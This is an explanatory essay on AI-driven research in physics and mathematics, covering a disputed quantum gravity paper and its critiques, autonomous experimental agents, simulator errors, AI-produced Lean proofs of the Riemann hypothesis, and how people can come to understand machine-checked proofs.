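`1/(1 + g) + 1/(2(1 + 2g)) + 1/(3(1 + 3g)) + …`

For g = 1, this sum is exactly 1. But the first term of its expansion in powers of g is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. So a finite answer is possible even where the standard approximation fails, though that doesn't show this theory is right.

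The most precise check concerns the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many internal states it could have. If s is the standard value, which is proportional to the black hole's surface area, the theory gives

`entropy = s + (106/45) log s + smaller terms`

The fraction, 106/45, matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen published in 2012 using a different method. This is a demanding test, because few wrong calculations would happen to give the same fraction. The match would have been better evidence if Sen's answer had not already been known, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get the number they expect.

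The match is also between two calculations, not between a calculation and a measurement, because nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, s is about 10^77 and the correction is only about 420.

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, rejects the claim that the paper establishes a theory of quantum gravity. He thinks the work on Einstein's equations is sound but objects to what follows. The order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories. He also suggests three tests for any candidate theory.

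| Test | What the paper reports | Oppenheim's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Does it get the entropy of a black hole by counting states? | The standard formula and Sen's correction | It uses an older argument without counting states, and the proof that there are finitely many assumes what it sets out to show |
| Are its results independent of the coordinates used? | It uses this property to derive other results | It imposes the property without showing that any theory has it |
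| Does it reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small? | Einstein's equations and a first quantum correction | It relies on a quantum Hamiltonian, which governs change over time, that it never constructs |

Oppenheim (2026) defends a rival theory in *Postquantum gravity*, so he is not a neutral judge. But his objections refer to specific steps, which other physicists can check whatever they think of his theory.

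Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and assess how the paper dealt with each. They found 21 and judged that the paper solved one, avoided seven, used assumptions to get past six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of the agents' work. A day later, another physics blogger skimmed the paper, discussed it with Claude and concluded in *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (atdotde, 2026) that important issues remained. The two assessments are not fully independent because both used Claude.

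The paper presents no experimental test. Some proposed experiments could show whether gravity is quantum at all. In Oppenheim's theory, gravity is not quantum and an object's apparent weight fluctuates at random. SciTechDaily describes a proposal to look for these fluctuations by measuring a mass very precisely. Finding them would count against Chandrasekaran's theory. Another experiment would look for signs that gravity had entangled two masses, meaning that it had created a quantum link between them. *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) cites an argument that such entanglement would be sufficient evidence of quantum effects in gravity. But it would support other quantum theories of gravity as much as Chandrasekaran's.

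### Systems that run their own experiments

Some AI systems can already test their hypotheses on real equipment. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) describes AHOIS, a group of agents that experiments with light in a multimode fibre, which transforms the light in complicated ways. A critic agent checks whether each hypothesis is physically possible, looks for counterexamples and works out what result would refute it. If the agents specify that result before they run the experiment, they can't reinterpret a failure as a success.

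AHOIS can pose only questions it can test with its equipment, so people still limit its choice of questions by deciding what to build. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) cites other agents that have worked with a particle accelerator, quantum-computing experiments and quantum sensors.

AI agents in particle physics often analyse data that people have already collected. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) discusses one such agent at the BESIII collider experiment, where physicists remain closely involved in the analysis.

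*Experiments in Agentic AI for Science* (2026) proposes a more independent agent, DeepQCD. It would look for contradictions in what physicists know, write new equations to explain them, and run those equations in a simulator to see whether the simulated data resolved the contradiction. This could show that an equation, if true, would explain the contradiction. But many false equations could pass the same check, so someone would still have to test a new prediction from the equation.

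### How slow checks limit a loop

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checks are almost free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Much of experimental physics has the same problem.

The table compares the fastest possible rates for a few checks. The proof-checking time comes from Sutherland's instructions for the Riemann proof. The simulation is assumed to take a millisecond, and the laboratory times follow from the pendulum's 2-second swing.

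| Checker | Task | Time for one check | Checks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The whole Riemann proof | Under 4 minutes | More than 360 |
| Simulator | One swing of an ideal pendulum | 1 millisecond | 86 million |
| Laboratory | Ten swings at 1 radian | 21 seconds | About 4,000 |
| Laboratory | Telling a²/8 from a²/16 at 0.1 radians | 5.7 hours | 4 |

The measurement in the last row is slow because of noise. Suppose each timing of ten swings has a random error of about 0.1 seconds, while the two formulas differ by 0.0125 seconds. Averaging n timings divides the error by √n, so reducing it to a quarter of the difference takes 1,024 timings. At 20 seconds each, these timings take 5.7 hours, even if resetting the pendulum takes no time.

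A pendulum is also about the simplest experiment there is. Even investigations that need only a computer can be slow. ScientistTwo's machine-learning projects took two to three days each. Guevara and colleagues note that Standard Model calculations agree with experiment to 14 decimal places, but only after more than half a century of analytic and numerical work.

Cost also affects which questions a system poses. If an experiment costs 100,000 times as much as a simulation with the same chance of success, the system will choose the experiment only for a reward 100,000 times as large. Otherwise it will pose questions that its simulator can answer. A designer could reward only results confirmed by experiment, but the system would then have to wait for laboratory results.

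While an AI system waits for experiments to test its results, it could build on results that might turn out to be wrong. Zitnik suggests that AI keep a record linking each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. If the record also showed which later results depended on each hypothesis, scientists could use it to find everything that needed rechecking after an experiment contradicted a hypothesis.

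### When the simulator is wrong

A system that relies on a simulator can end up studying the simulator's mistakes. For example, a crude simulator might move a pendulum forward in steps of a hundredth of a second, using only its speed and acceleration at the start of each step. The small error in each step would make a frictionless pendulum with a 2-second period swing about 10% wider every cycle. The system would wrongly conclude that a pendulum left alone keeps gaining energy. It could fit a precise law to this growth, and the law would pass a test on held-out data from the same simulator.

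This mistake is easy to catch. With steps a tenth as long, the growth falls to about 1% per swing, whereas a real effect would not depend on step length. A second simulator that used a different method, or a check that total energy stayed constant, would also expose it. None of these checks would catch an error in the physics built into every simulator.

A reward for surprising results makes the problem worse, because a mistake in the simulator can look like a discovery. Suppose the simulator answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and all 100 wrong answers look surprising. If ten correct answers are also surprising, 100 of the 110 apparent discoveries (91%) are errors, even though the simulator is right 99% of the time. A system that chose its next questions by following up these results would spend most of its time in areas where the simulator is wrong.

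The laboratory could detect this drift with a few experiments by testing the surprising answers, about nine in ten of which would fail. If it instead tested ten of the 10,000 answers at random, there would be a 90% chance that all ten were right and the drift went unnoticed.

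## Can people come to understand what only machines have checked?

People can probably come to understand many proofs that only machines have checked, but somebody usually has to rewrite the proof first. By early December 2026, two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians could describe its plan, but its hardest step was available in full only in Lean. If an AI system had also posed the problem, people would need to learn why it was worth solving too.

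### Knowing that, knowing why and using the idea

Suppose Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that 27 cents is the largest amount that 5-cent and 8-cent stamps can't make. Anyone who trusts the kernel knows this is true. But the proof might work through dozens of cases without showing why the answer is 27.

To see why, we can sort the amounts by their remainder after division by 5. The 8-cent stamps alone make 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32, which have the remainders 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2. Adding 5-cent stamps then gives every larger amount with the same remainder. The last remainder to appear is 2, at 32 cents, so the largest amount the stamps can't make is 5 less than that, or 27. For values a and b, the same reasoning gives (a − 1)b − a, which is the product minus the sum. It also explains why there is no largest such amount for 4-cent and 6-cent stamps, which never give a remainder of 1 or 3 after division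 by 4.

The formula covers only two stamp values, but the idea behind it works for more. With 6-, 9- and 20-cent stamps, the last remainder to appear on division by 6 is 1, which first occurs at 49 cents (20 + 20 + 9). The largest impossible amount is therefore 49 − 6 = 43 cents. Working this out is a harder test than repeating the explanation, because it requires applying the idea to a new case.

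### Is a reliable answer enough?

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. As a warning, he described his own work in the 1970s, when he proved so many results about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other mathematicians soon left the field. He thought he had given them finished theorems without the way of thinking behind them.

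Tao raised a similar worry about AI in September 2026, before anyone had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. He wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer alone would have little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work.

The opposing view is that a reliable answer is often enough. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer need the "if", whether or not anyone understands the proof. But she considers the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part, since hardly anyone doubted it and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros. She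 is more interested in the new links between branches of mathematics that the code probably contains.

Both views can be right, because people want different things from mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch say it has four functions: discovering truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools and teaching people to think. An engineer can use a mathematical tool without knowing why it works, but a theorem that nobody understands adds little to culture and doesn't teach people to think.

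### Three long proofs

Mathematicians had to live with proofs that hardly anyone could check long before 2026.

| Theorem | First proof | Size | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any flat map | Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, 1976 | Nearly 2,000 map fragments, checked by computer | A proof with 633 fragments (1997) and a formal proof (2005) |
| No packing of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges (the Kepler conjecture) | Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson, 1998 | About 300 pages and 3 gigabytes of computer files | A formal proof (2014) |
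| The classification of finite simple groups | About 100 authors, announced as complete in 1983 | More than 10,000 pages | A missing part of about 1,200 pages (2004), a rewriting planned at about 5,000 pages, and a formal proof (2026) |

Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture mainly made people more certain of it. The referees had said they were 99% sure the proof was right, and the formal version removed the remaining doubt. To prepare for the formalisation, Hales reorganised the written argument into pieces that people could formalise separately, which also made it easier to follow.

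The later proof of the four-colour theorem needed only about a third as many fragments as the original, but checking 633 cases still doesn't explain why four colours are enough. Thurston thought the controversy over the original proof came from people's desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct.

The classification has taken the longest to rewrite. The work began while many of the people who knew the original proof were still active, and it was unfinished after three decades. If only a few experts understand a proof, a field can lose that understanding when they retire, even though the papers remain available.

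### What people understand of the Riemann proof

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. All three relied heavily on AI and came with Lean proofs, so the order had little to do with how certain the results were.

- **Most digested:** a proof, written for people to read, that solutions to the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity can blow up.
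- **Partly digested:** a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. The strategy is broadly clear, but somebody still has to write the proof up properly.
- **Least digested:** the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

People do much of the work of making AI-assisted proofs understandable. Before Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced an earlier result about fluids in September, they spent weeks reworking arguments that contained a lot of AI input. Buckmaster then explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. The strategy is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each ripple until the ripple takes over. On 20 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could yet have explained the whole Riemann proof in this way.

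Its general plan became clear quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes three steps.

1. Number theory puts an upper limit on a certain combination of sums over the primes. For values of x between Y and Y^(3/2), with Y as large as anyone likes, the combination is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as anyone likes.
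2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than 1/2, it would have an effect on these sums that the limit rules out. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros in question come in mirror pairs. One with a real part of 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6, which step 2 excludes. Every real part must therefore be exactly 1/2.

Steps 2 and 3 are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts" (about 1,000 when x = 1,000,000), each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Someone who knows the three steps can see why the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the limit holds.

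The written accounts leave the same step unproved. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality like the one in step 1, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, though it works through the simplest case in full. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a much more direct derivation, which also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved.

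Many people are trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear about it. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

### Making a proof shorter

Much of the 250,000-page ordinary-language version of the original proof was padding. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

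Volunteers tried to shorten a formal proof with an automatic tool that deletes whatever the final theorem doesn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. Most of the rest built the mathematical tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib didn't yet contain.

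Improving on this required shorter routes to the same tools, which Luke Sernau's team found with Claude for the compact edition of 25 November. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one with Mathlib already installed.

At the original's ratio of code to text, the compact edition's 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, about as long as the part that was missing from the classification. But the ratio may be different for the compact edition. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026), varies a good deal between subjects. The written version could be longer if compact code fits more reasoning into each line, or shorter if a good author leaves out routine steps.

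People may need a longer version than the compact one that suits a checker. Sernau's team also released a readable edition with about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one, plus notes and a guide for readers.

### Separating out the reusable parts

A reader can also split a proof into pieces and study them one at a time. The reader first finds a short statement that much of the argument depends on, then replaces its proof with an assumption and has the kernel check that everything else still follows. People can then read the rest of the argument without opening the files that prove the assumed statement.

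The illustrated guide reports two checks of this kind on the Riemann proof. One takes the limit on the prime sums as an explicit assumption, and two kernels confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. An analyst can therefore study steps 2 and 3 properly without knowing what a theta lift is.

A lemma that stands on its own can also be useful in other work. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several people who have built on OpenAI's October results. Murphy took a theorem about where relatives of the zeta function have no zeros and used it in Lean proofs about a different topic, the class numbers of certain number systems. Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division).

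These examples show that using a result elsewhere doesn't always require understanding it. Murphy needed to trust only the statement of the theorem. Extending the matrix bound took more than that, because the original theorem doesn't cover other fields. A research loop could build a large library of trusted, usable lemmas while leaving nearly all of the ideas behind them unusable.

### Checking an explanation against the formal proof

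AI can write explanations far faster than people can read them, so the explanations need some kind of check. The work on the Riemann proof suggests a procedure.

1. Divide the formal proof into components. The illustrated guide has 14.
2. Have a model draft an explanation of each component.
3. Link every mathematical claim in the draft to the Lean code it describes. The guide maps 107 definitions and theorems in this way.
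4. If the draft says that one claim implies another, state that implication in Lean and have the kernel check it.
5. Ask an expert to read the result and to try a related problem with it.

The third step shows only that the code exists, and the model may still have misread it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, used a classifier to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and the guesses matched a language model's reading only about half the time. This disagreement is a small reason to be careful about trusting either method's account of what a file is for.

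The fourth step is much stronger, but it can't check a remark such as "this is the key idea". One could test such a remark by giving the explanation to a weaker model that couldn't prove the lemma before. If the model now can, and a different explanation of the same length doesn't help, the remark is probably right. A related approach is to train models to write solutions that weaker readers can check, though a reader can confirm every line of a proof without understanding its main idea.

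Explanations for the public are even harder to check, because they have to leave out most of the mathematics. Dunn (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive introduction written by Claude Fable 5.2, with a chapter on the new proof. A reader could learn a lot from it about the zeta function without being able to tell whether the chapter describes the proof correctly.

### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

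Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Chess is where researchers have tested most directly whether experts can learn something from a superhuman system that no human knew.

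In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero. They started with positions where AlphaZero had considered several continuations and found one clearly better. If z stands for the numbers inside the network when it considers a continuation, they searched for a pattern v such that

`v · z(chosen continuation) ≥ v · z(rejected continuation)`

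The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, so v measures something that the good continuations have more of. This quality is a candidate concept, even if chess players have no word for it.

Most candidates were useless for teaching, so the team applied two filters. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version choose better moves in new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games already expressed as well as AlphaZero's games did.

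Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on the remaining concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging. But each attempted only a dozen or so positions per stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to about one extra position. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage.

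The grandmasters learned from examples, without an explanation in words, and may have been able to use a concept without being able to say what it was. A mathematician could perhaps learn this way from a series of well-chosen problems, but would eventually have to state the idea precisely to use it in a proof. The method also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which AI companies rarely share for their best models.

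### When the question is new as well

Mathematicians had a head start on the Riemann proof because they had thought about the problem since 1859. An earlier result about the zeta function shows how much this helps. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two thirds of the function's zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. The previous record was slightly above 5/12.

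*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October. Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (November 2026) derives the result again from older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude did. Within about three months, people could explain the result in several ways and had taken it further, so AI doesn't seem to have spoiled this field.

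A self-posed problem would have no older papers like these to connect it to. Suppose the stamp loop defines a set of stamps as "balanced" if, for every amount n up to N, the largest amount the stamps can't make, they can make exactly one of n and N − n. It then proves that any pair of stamps with values above 1 and no common factor is balanced. A reader could understand both the definition and the theorem without knowing why anyone would want to define balanced sets.

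Stamps of 3 and 5 cents, for example, can make 0, 3, 5 and 6 cents, but not 7, 4, 2 or 1. The largest impossible amount, N, is 7, and each amount in the first list pairs with one in the second to add up to 7. So exactly half of the amounts from 0 to N are impossible, and a person can count them without listing them. Adding a 7-cent stamp breaks the pattern, because N is now 4 and 2 would have to be its own partner. It then makes sense to ask which sets of stamps are balanced, meaning that their amounts pair up as they do for 3 and 5.

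When an AI research system sets its own problem, the explanation should include the examples that suggested the problem, what the new definition makes easier and a case where the pattern fails. The system could save all this when it poses the problem. That record would be more trustworthy than a reason the model gave afterwards, which might be plausible but have nothing to do with how the problem arose. Anthropic published Claude's account of how it had reached the August result, along with a paper, a formal proof and a shorter informal note. Readers would need the original logs to check how accurate that account is.

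If a loop ran without supervision, people would also have no human author to ask about its results. Tao noted that with the Riemann proof, they at least have one to talk to. People could question the model, but they would have to check its answers as they would any other AI-written explanation.

A bare answer to a problem that a machine set itself would also be worth less. Mathematicians have a century of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis and would follow from knowing only that it is true, but nobody has proved anything that assumes a statement like "all these stamps are balanced".

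### Could production outrun explanation?

If understanding a proof requires reading every line, AI systems can already produce proofs faster than a person can understand them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts Claude's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem at about 14 million lines. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need 486 days to finish it, and in that time the same system could produce 44 more proofs of that size. Famous results are also coming faster. Pagel counted about three well-known open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, and 13 solved or claimed in 2026.

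However, most results need few readers. Many mathematicians use the classification of finite simple groups without having read its proof, and nobody needs to study every lemma in the original Riemann code. Etingof and Gerovitch write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. At one an hour, one system would produce 8,760 a year. If one in a thousand deserved a full explanation, a small group of experts could manage the nine or so each year.

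They would still have to find the nine. Later use is a reasonable guide, since a lemma that hundreds of other proofs depend on probably deserves an explanation. But that evidence comes late, and in a research loop the later proofs may also be about questions that nobody understands. The loop could avoid some of these problems by explaining a new concept before building on it more than, say, ten times. People would then have far fewer concepts to learn, although the loop would run more slowly.
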